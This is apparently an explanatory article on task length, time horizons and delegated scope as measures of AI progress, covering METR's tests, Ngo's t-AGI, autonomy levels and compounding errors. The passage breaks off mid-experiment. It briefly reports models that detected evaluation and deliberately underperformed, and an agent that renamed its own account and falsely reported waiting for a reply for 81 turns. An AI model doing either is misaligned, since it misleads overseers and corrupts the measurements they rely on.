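# Task length and delegated scope as measures of AI progress toward general capability

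## Task length, success rate and scope: what is being measured

The best AI systems of spring 2026 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more, according to tests by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In AI laboratories' records of their own research work from the same year, systems succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person a few hours, and 80% of the time at tasks that take minutes.

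Both figures measure, in human working time, how long a task an AI system can finish by itself. Researchers and companies use such figures to describe how fast AI is improving and how much of a job it can take over. Some forecasters also use them to estimate the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as competent as people across most kinds of cognitive work. One figure is 16 hours and the other is minutes because the tasks and the standards of success differ.

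### Agents, and why percentages run out

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make it act, engineers connect it to a scaffold (some writers say "harness"), software that gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, keeps a record of what has happened, and runs a loop. On each pass, the model picks an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit on time or cost.

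An AI agent is "a model configured within a control loop", together with its interface and permissions (Zhu and Cai, 2026, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*). Zhu and Cai cite work on coding agents in which different commands and feedback changed performance even when the model stayed the same. A test score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. METR tests scaffolds on a small practice set of tasks before it measures a new model, according to its page of current results and definitions, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

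Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a system answers correctly. These scores can rank two systems on the same test, but they are much less useful for measuring how far apart the systems are. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the leading score on a set of PhD-level science questions had risen from about 75% to 85% in under a year, while the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, had risen from about 5% to 25%. It is unclear whether the ten-point gain represents less progress than the twenty-point gain. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale.

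Once systems solve even a test's hardest items most of the time, the test is saturated, and its score can barely move whatever the next system learns to do. Someone then writes a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a chart full of short, steep lines, each measuring something different, with no long-term trend to draw through them. The writers of harder tests also often pick questions because current models fail them, which biases the tests.

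### Task length and time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing the percentage with a duration. They start from task length, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Correcting a typo on a web page takes under a minute. Fixing a bug in a small program might take an hour, building a simple phone app a few weeks, and running the project that replaces a hospital's booking system a year or more. The METR team's own examples range from identifying which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds), through repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), to making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).

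Task length can be measured on one scale from seconds to years, so a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2026 can appear on the same chart. Another reason for choosing length was that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step, an observation made in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that presented the research to a wider public.

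The definition also requires a task to be a single, connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

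The other convention concerns whose time to count. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that takes the maintainer an hour can therefore take a contractor more than one working day.

A time horizon is the task length at which researchers estimate that a system succeeds at a stated rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour for fixing bugs should fix about half of the bugs that would each take a programmer an hour. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it would fix four out of five, is shorter, often by a lot. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the same test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's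 Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

A 50% success rate could mean that the agent always solves half of the tasks, or that it has an even chance on each. METR found something in between for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who knew in advance which tasks fell into which group could do far better than the horizon suggests, but often nobody knows this.

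Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that unreliability has always been the central weakness of these systems. His objection holds for payroll, since software that pays people correctly half the time is worthless. But a 50% success rate may be very useful when results are easy to check, as in searching for a faster version of a program. No single success rate suits every use, so a time horizon means little unless the success rate is given with it.

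### Delegation, scope and intervention

Delegation means handing a task to a system that then works without step-by-step direction. For example, a programmer delegates when they tell an agent to fix a bug and report back when the tests pass, but not when they ask a chatbot about the bug and paste in the line it suggests.

Delegated scope is how much of the job the person hands over. It can widen a long way, as these examples from a tennis club's software show:

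| Delegated scope | Example | What stays with the person |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Correct a typo on the sign-up page | Spotting the typo, and everything else |
| A specified task | Fix the bug that logs members out | Naming the fault and what counts as fixed |
| A project | Build an app for booking courts | Stating the purpose and judging the result |
| The choice of goals | Run the club's software and decide what to build next | Setting a budget and reviewing now and then |

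Longer tasks tend to have broader scope, but not always. Translating a 900-page manual with a fixed glossary takes months, even though the task is already specified. Deciding which of two products to drop may take an afternoon, but it involves choosing goals.

OpenAI's description of its "automated research intern" specifies both task length and scope. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the term covers tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The scope is narrow, because the tasks must be well-defined and done under human direction, with people at the company still setting the research priorities. Test results often leave scope unclear. In a METR note (2026), one of the horizon paper's main authors asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager for three years, or could do that person's job with no feedback at all.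 The author concludes that the tests cannot settle this, because none of their tasks involves a back-and-forth with a human.

Scope also depends on permission. Zhu and Cai point out that a model may have broad credentials or no authority to act, regardless of how capable it is. The work people delegate therefore reflects their trust and access rules as well as the system's skill.

An intervention occurs when a person corrects, redirects or completes an agent's work during a delegated task. If the agent building the booking app chooses a payment service that the club cannot use, and the treasurer tells it to switch, that is one intervention. Some records count a task as successful even if a person intervened. In OpenAI's September account, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*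 gave success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own, including 46% for tasks of two to four hours. Agents on METR's tests get no human help, so anyone comparing such records with those tests has to check whether the records include successes that involved interventions.

### Human time, running time and steps

A horizon describes how demanding a task is, measured by the time a human needs to complete it, not the time the agent takes. The most common misreading, which METR rejects outright, is that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can work alone for 16 hours.

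An invented task shows how far apart the quantities can get. A museum's online shop charges overseas customers the wrong postage, and the museum asks an agent to find the fault and repair it. A skilled programmer who has never seen the code would need two hours, most of them spent reading. The agent tries three times, each time from scratch:

| Attempt | Human time | Running time | Steps | Result |
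|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 2 hours | 9 minutes | 35 | Fixed |
| Same actions, slow connection to the model | 2 hours | 40 minutes | 35 | Fixed |
| Agent misreads an error message and keeps retrying one repair | 2 hours | 70 minutes | 260 | Not fixed |

The task length is two hours in every row because every run attempted the same task. The run with the most steps and the longest running time failed, but anyone who took long runs as a sign of ability would rank it first.

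*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a logged run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, and both made things worse. The paper notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a high step count often reflects errors.

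METR finds that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. This measure of running time is a good indicator of how heavily the staff use agents, but it doesn't show how hard the work was.

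Human time also doesn't measure how long an agent can safely run unsupervised, as Zhu and Cai point out about METR's measure. The museum's agent needs nine minutes for a task that takes a person two hours, and it could delete the customer records in the third minute.

### Three claims about horizons

People who cite horizon figures usually have one or more of these claims in mind:

- **Growth:** the best time horizon rises steadily. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.
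- **Generality:** a longer horizon means more general capability, that is, competence across most of the cognitive work people do, as opposed to skill in one field. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes the hope behind the measure as an "omnibenchmark", able to rate roughly any model on roughly any task.
- **Delegation:** a horizon measured on tests predicts what people can hand over in real work.

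The growth claim can be true even if the other two are false, because it concerns only the slope of the trend on one family of tasks. Those tasks are mostly software work, self-contained and automatically scored. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, and they argue that the trend would still matter if every absolute figure were off by a factor of ten. That is a reasonable defence of the growth claim, but an error that large would be critical for somebody deciding what to delegate now.

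Suppose the horizon on tests goes from 4 hours to 8 to 16, and the horizon in an office is always a twentieth of that, going from 12 minutes to 24 to 48. Both grow at the same rate, but a manager who delegates ten-hour jobs because of the 16-hour figure will be disappointed most of the time. Because the ratio is constant, she could correct for the gap by dividing the test figure by 20. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI and Google records, that the gap is widening. If so, no fixed correction will work.

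The METR author also warns in a note that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, and that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more human labour.

Whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with each multiplication of human time, and found that tasks barely get harder for the systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on the usual chart.

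The generality claim can also fail because progress on tasks a computer can check may not carry over to work that depends on judgment. Horizon tests consist largely of such tasks, and developers improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes and works best where a computer can check them. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), showed mixed results of this kind. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

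Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. This is a fair warning against inferring general capability from the chart, but it does not undermine the narrower finding that AI systems have become much better at longer software tasks. People probably make the broader inference because it usually holds for humans. A programmer who can finish a demanding two-day job alone can nearly always also follow a film, judge the mood of a room and notice that instructions make no sense. There is no similar basis for the inference with AI systems, and METR itself expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

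## Proposals to grade general capability by task length and by delegated scope

The idea that longer tasks reveal more general capability predates METR's tests. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed one version in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), which treats AGI as a matter of degree. He defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. He sets no limit on how long the system runs or how many copies work at once, because he expects that a system that can do a task at all will nearly always do it cheaply.

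| Time t | Some of the tasks at which a t-AGI would beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects, spotting ungrammatical sentences |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions, learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
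| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, becoming proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo stops at a year because he thinks people can nearly always split longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require understanding the whole. To cover abilities beyond any one person's, he adds the number of people as a second quantity. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t, and he thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working for a year.

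The standard for a t-AGI is much stricter than the standard for a time horizon of the same length. A time horizon requires only a given success rate on a set of mostly software tasks. A one-day AGI would have to negotiate deals and review papers better than most professionals who do that work. A system with a 16-hour horizon therefore may not be even a one-hour AGI.

One reader of Ngo's post asked how to classify a system that is a one-second AGI at some tasks and a one-day AGI at others. Ngo's definition classifies the system by t, the task length it manages on most tasks. This leaves out how much that length varies between tasks, which a person deciding what to delegate would most want to know.

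### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He also listed feats that he thought neural networks would more likely than not manage by the end of 2025, and others at which the best humans would still be ahead. He specified no tests for most of them, so some of these verdicts are rough:

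| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, though not the most complex ones | Largely right. Commercial tools were building and publishing simple web apps from a written description. |
| AI beats any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes | Wrong as worded. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's tests, so it probably still failed some 10-minute tasks. |
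| AI generates coherent five-minute films | Probably wrong. Video models typically produced clips lasting seconds, which people edited together. |
| AI writes better multi-step plans than any human, averaged across many fields | Unsettled, for lack of an agreed test. |
| The best humans are still better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days | Right. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of under five hours. |

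Ngo also expected human-level situational awareness, meaning that a model understands that it is a neural network and how its actions affect the world. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately underperformed. These results show some situational awareness in controlled settings, but they don't establish human-level awareness.

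Ngo's predictions about software did well, but those that used the word "any" did badly. We would expect this if the length of task a system can handle varies a lot between kinds of work, although a handful of predictions can't establish that it does.

### Kokotajlo's faster curve

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also worked at OpenAI at the time, asked Ngo in the comments how long it would be before AI could act coherently over several days. Ngo estimated six to seven years, which he called a very haphazard answer. He treated a day as 10,000 seconds and assumed that t was one second in 2023 and would grow tenfold every 18 months. At that rate, t doubles about every 5.4 months, a little faster than the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues later measured on software tasks. Ngo added that more careful study could probably persuade him to double or halve the 18 months.

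Kokotajlo thought that the growth rate itself would rise. He replied with a table that put his own guesses beside his reading of Ngo's:

| Year | Ngo's t, as Kokotajlo read it | Kokotajlo's t |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds (8 minutes) | Infinite ("singularity") |

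Kokotajlo extended Ngo's column to 10,000 seconds in 2029 and a million seconds in 2032, or about 35 eight-hour working days. In that column the task length, t, grows four- or fivefold each year. In Kokotajlo's own column it triples, then grows nearly sevenfold, then twentyfold.

He gave two reasons for the acceleration. He expected that a system really good at all 2,000-second tasks would need only a bit more scaling and tuning to generalise to much longer ones, and that it would automate much of AI research, so the next tenfold gain would arrive sooner. He admitted that his view and Ngo's are hard to tell apart until "it's pretty much too late".

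Kokotajlo wrote that his numbers stand for systems able to do "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks" of that length or less. Nobody has measured t in that sense, so METR's results can't grade this table directly. GPT-5's 50% horizon in 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes, or about 8,200 seconds, which is more than 80 times Kokotajlo's figure for that year and more than 300 times Ngo's. The gap makes both forecasts look far too cautious, but it mostly shows how much further AI had progressed on software than on other work, or how much easier it is to succeed half the time than to beat most experts. A later commenter thought Kokotajlo's view was holding up well because horizons had grown and the growth seemed to be speeding up, though this supports the shape of his curve only on software tasks.

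### Effective horizon length: feedback in training

The word "horizon" had another meaning in AI forecasting before METR used it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. One of her inputs was the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, counted in seconds from the model's point of view, is needed on average during training to determine whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

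A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback at every word, so its effective horizon is about a second. A model that learned to run companies only from whether each company eventually succeeded would have an effective horizon of years. In Cotra's model, roughly:

*training computation = computation per second of experience × effective horizon in seconds × number of samples needed*

With the other two terms fixed, a horizon a hundred times longer makes training a hundred times more expensive.

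The same system can have a very different task length and effective horizon length, since the first describes the work a person hands over and the second describes how the model learned. For example, developers might train an agent almost entirely on next-word prediction, with feedback every second or so, and then have it repair faults that take a programmer two hours.

Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed, among other things, about how far the length of tasks people can delegate can diverge from the length of feedback loops in training. In the same comment thread, he wrote that she and two other researchers had in mind something like 10^36 arithmetic operations to train a general system, because they assumed it would need a great deal of practice on long tasks. He estimated about 10^29, ten million times less, because he expected training on mostly short tasks, with a little fine-tuning on longer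 ones, to be enough. If he is right, the length of tasks people can delegate could grow quickly while the feedback loops stay short.

### Levels of capability and what they unlock

Ngo's scale fixes the breadth of a system's ability (most cognitive tasks) and its quality (better than most experts), and lets time vary. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, instead varies performance on one axis and generality on the other, and doesn't include task length.

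Performance has five levels. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. Generality has two values, narrow and general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks. To count as Competent AGI, a system must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Ngo's one-year AGI would meet or exceed that standard.

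Two decisions by Morris and colleagues matter for measuring delegation. They grade what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it, since laws and social customs can hold back a capable system. They also decline to fix the list of tasks or the share a system must pass, arguing that nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the scheme with making generality explicit, but finds that the link from percentiles to levels needs further specification and that no procedure governs how the levels may change. Two careful people could therefore place the same system at different levels.

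A separate scale covers how people use a system. Morris and colleagues define six levels of autonomy and estimate which capability level "unlocks" each one, meaning that people could successfully deploy and adopt AI in that role:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability at which this becomes likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | None needed |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates mundane parts | Competent narrow AI |
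| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI, or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI, or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does some sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

This table makes delegated scope depend on general capability. Full autonomy comes only when a system matches the top 1% of skilled adults on most cognitive work. But by late 2025, agents on METR's tests were finishing software tasks of several hours without human help, well before any system was widely accepted as having reached that level.

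Morris and colleagues partly allowed for this. They expected general systems to develop unevenly, and wrote that a system might unlock higher autonomy for tasks that match its strengths. The table seems reasonable for their example of a level-5 system, a personal assistant that acts for someone without supervision. But for a specified task with a checkable result, people can hand over the work much earlier than the table suggests.

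A higher level of autonomy isn't always better. Morris and colleagues point out that a learner driver may need a car with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are available, and that people may develop an AGI and choose not to run it autonomously.

### Profiles and the role of the user

A single scale will misplace some systems if capability and autonomy can vary independently. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead give each system a profile of four scores from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much the system can change its surroundings, weighted by how consequential those surroundings are, so a modest power over the physical world counts for more than the same power inside a simulation. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must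 balance and sequence. Generality is the range of tasks the system handles.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four systems but less general than either chatbot. AlphaGo gets the same autonomy score as Claude, although it can only play Go. These scores are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements, and they write that consistent measurement still needs work. But the ordering is hard to dispute, and it means that a system can take over a whole job without being able to do many jobs.

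They use task length only as a proxy for goal complexity. Following Kwa and colleagues, they suggest estimating the complexity of a system's goals from the length of the tasks it completes, measured against human effort. They also list sources of complexity that length can miss, such as several simultaneous objectives or a constraint like "achieve X without letting Y happen". A 15-minute taxi ride is a short task, but the car has to balance safety, speed and the passenger's comfort throughout, so Waymo scores as high as Claude on goal complexity.

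Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate autonomy from capability altogether. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a choice the developer makes. Their levels take their names from what is left for the user to do. To show that capability need not change between levels, they keep one agent, one set of tools and one request throughout, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022:

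- **Operator:** the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
- **Collaborator:** they divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
- **Consultant:** the agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
- **Approver:** the agent contacts the user only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off.
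- **Observer:** the agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off.

The task has the same length in all five cases because a person would need the same time to write the report, but the agent does a different share of the work in each. A statement that an agent handles one-day tasks is therefore incomplete unless it includes the user's role.

Scales like this have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. It adopts Feng and colleagues' levels for AI agents. Laboratories now have their own scales for research work, including OpenAI's "research intern" and Anthropic's automation levels.

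Feng and colleagues also propose measuring autonomy with what they call an assisted evaluation. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen pass rate, a standby user begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, then by answering questions, then by sharing the work. The least user involvement at which the agent reaches the pass rate determines its autonomy level.

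This procedure fits awkwardly with the claim that autonomy is a design choice, because the help an agent needs to pass depends largely on its capability. That dependence is an advantage for measuring delegation. Running the procedure at several task lengths would show how much human help a system needs at each length, which neither a time horizon nor an autonomy level measures. Feng and colleagues report no results from the procedure and warn that repeating the tasks at each level of help could be costly.

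How much people delegate also depends on what they expect an agent to do. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of criteria and tests for agents, describes research in which some users hesitated to give an agent any instructions because they could not tell how far it would go in carrying them out. Such users will delegate less than the agent could manage, whatever its level.

### Duration among eleven characteristics

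Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting up work. They list eleven characteristics of a task that affect whether and how to delegate it: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Contextuality is how much background information the task requires and how sensitive that information is. Duration is how long the task is expected to run, which is closer to running time than to task length.

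Several of these factors can outweigh task length. Sending a press release takes a minute but cannot be undone. Labelling 50,000 archive photographs takes a person months, but an archivist can check a sample and correct mistakes later. Many organisations would let an agent label the photographs before they let it send the press release.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition" for work that is hard to check. The delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. They add that very short, low-stakes and predictable tasks may not be worth handling this way, because the arranging and checking would take more resources than the work itself.

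The list of characteristics is a good guide to what length leaves out. The splitting procedure is less convincing, because Tomašev and colleagues offer it as a design, without experiments, and it relies on the assumption that checks on the pieces add up to a check on the whole. Every calculation in the plans for a footbridge can be correct even if nobody wants to cross where the bridge will be. Somebody still has to judge the project as a whole, however many pieces it is split into.

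### From length to generality, premise by premise

None of these scales shows that a system able to do longer tasks is more general. Ngo's idea relies on an argument for this that he leaves partly implicit. It can be put in three steps:

1. Long tasks contain many kinds of subtask.
2. Developers cannot train a system in advance for all the tasks this produces.
3. So a system that succeeds at long tasks must have general skill.

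Planning a conference illustrates the first step of the argument. Over a month, the organiser compares venues, reads contracts, negotiates with caterers, writes to speakers and reworks the schedule when one drops out. Few one-minute tasks require more than one or two of these abilities.

A ten-step project built from only 20 kinds of subtask can take about ten trillion forms (20^10). Morris and colleagues conclude that the ability to learn new skills is essential to generality, because nobody can optimise a system for every possible use beforehand. Ngo adds that the longer a language model works on a task, the less its situation resembles those in its training.

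The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A system doesn't need training on ten trillion projects if it has learned the 20 kinds of subtask separately and can chain them. This is close to what Kokotajlo expected when he wrote that practice on short tasks plus a little on long ones would suffice. Chaining is a useful skill, and may even be the hard part, but a system that can do it is still limited to those 20 kinds. The argument supports generality only across the kinds of subtask in the test. If nearly all the long tasks come from software, success shows general skill only at software.

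Some long tasks are repetitive. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who had helped design a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), replied to Ngo by comparing two one-month tasks. One is to summarise a 10,000-page book, which he thought AI might do soon if it couldn't already. The other is to do original research on an unfamiliar lidar design, which he thought language models would never do without new algorithmic breakthroughs. He argued that the kind of work matters more than its duration, because following a very long plot is mostly repetitive, while the lidar work required building up new concepts that depended on one another.

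Ngo answered that a summary is a forgiving task, where a little more skill gives a slightly better result, so a system can do passably well long before it matches an expert. He argued that a system would have to explore a similarly rich set of concepts to beat the summary a typical expert would write after a month with the book. This is a good defence of t-AGI, which requires beating experts. It works less well for a measure that counts a task as done once the result passes a fixed check, because such a measure gives forgiving and demanding tasks the same credit.

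**A short task that needs deep insight.** Byrnes also pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could give one-second answers to string theory questions that were far beyond any AI of 2023, and that a chess grandmaster needs only a second to find a strong move. Measured by time, these are among the shortest tasks. Ngo replied that the real task is the long study that made the quick answer possible, and that it is unfair to the AI to ask only about the expert's own specialty.

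That reply is reasonable, but it means that a task's length depends on what the person is assumed to know at the start. Byrnes suggested assuming a person who knows only what appears several times on the internet. METR chose skilled newcomers, who took far longer to complete its repairs than METR's own maintainers did. Counting study time also extends the scale past a year, since learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes longer than that. Another commenter used those examples against Ngo's claim that a one-year AGI could do basically everything.

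**Splitting long tasks into short ones.** Ngo stops his scale at a year, which assumes that longer projects can be split into shorter ones. But if people can divide a ten-year project into one-year parts, they can presumably divide some one-month projects into one-hour parts, and then a one-hour AGI with a good manager could finish the month's work. How much the finished work shows about the system depends on who divided the project. If a person divided it and combined the results, they delegated many short tasks and kept the part that required an overview. If the system did this itself, it has also shown that it can decide what the parts should be.

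METR's rule that a task must be a single connected piece of work excludes the easiest cases, but it still allows a large program with clean boundaries between its components, where each programmer needs to know very little about the rest.

Completing long tasks is the strongest evidence of general capability when the parts of each task are varied, depend on one another and differ from the training material. Long tasks have these features more often than short ones, which makes length a useful indicator. But a test designer could produce a suite of very long tasks that have none of them.

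### Learning efficiency and ability profiles

Some researchers would measure generality without using task length. François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system starts with and how much experience it gets. Suppose two systems can each complete a day-long tax audit, one after practising on a million audits and the other after seeing three. They have the same time horizon on audits, but Chollet would call the second system far more intelligent because it acquired the same skill from much less experience.

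Chollet's distinction exposes a gap in horizon measures, which record what a system can do but not how much practice it needed. An employer with a stack of audits may not care about the difference, but it matters when the work changes. The commenter who raised the training of surgeons argued that an AI able to do every existing profession, but unable to learn a new one, would still fall short of people.

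Ngo's scale partly allows for this. His one-hour tasks include learning the rules of a new game, and his one-month tasks include becoming proficient in a new field, so a t-AGI must be able to learn as well as perform. A time horizon reflects the ability to learn only if the test includes tasks that require learning something unfamiliar.

The other rival proposal grades AI by a profile of mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results, and examines AI systems with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. The AGI score is the sum of the scores for ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points. GPT-4 scored 27% and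 GPT-5 scored 57%.

A profile shows where a system is weak, which a horizon does not. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) extends the Google DeepMind levels in the same direction, with a taxonomy of human cognition for testing each system. The profile's total gives all ten abilities equal weight by convention, and a score of 57% doesn't mean that 57% of the work towards AGI is done. Morris and colleagues had also warned that tests from psychology might not be valid for machines. A person who scores well on a memory test usually has a good memory in daily life, but the same may not be true of a language model.

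GPT-5's results show how differently the two approaches can rate the same system. Like GPT-4, it scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information across sessions. Yet it succeeded about half the time on METR tasks that take people a little over two hours. A person who couldn't form lasting memories would struggle to hold almost any job, even if they were good at two-hour tasks. An agent can do two hours of human work in a single session, with a record of everything it has done so far available to it. In a job that lasts months, it has such a record only if it or someone else writes one.

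## What longer tasks demand of a system

In tests, agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, partly because the chances of failing at each step accumulate. An agent that can do one day's work may therefore fail at a two-day job, even if the second day's work is no harder than the first.

### Errors that compound

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then finishes with probability p^n, so it succeeds half the time when

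*n = ln 2 / (−ln p)*

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step can finish tasks ten times as long, even though its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete, so task length can keep doubling while the gains in accuracy per step become very small.

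The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption holds for real agents. A coding agent, for example, can run the tests, see one fail and try something else. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and they ran an experiment to measure how accuracy changes over a long task.

### An experiment with running totals

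The experiment tests execution, or carrying out a plan, separately from planning and factual knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. It then receives one word per turn, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−40), the correct replies are 12 and −28.

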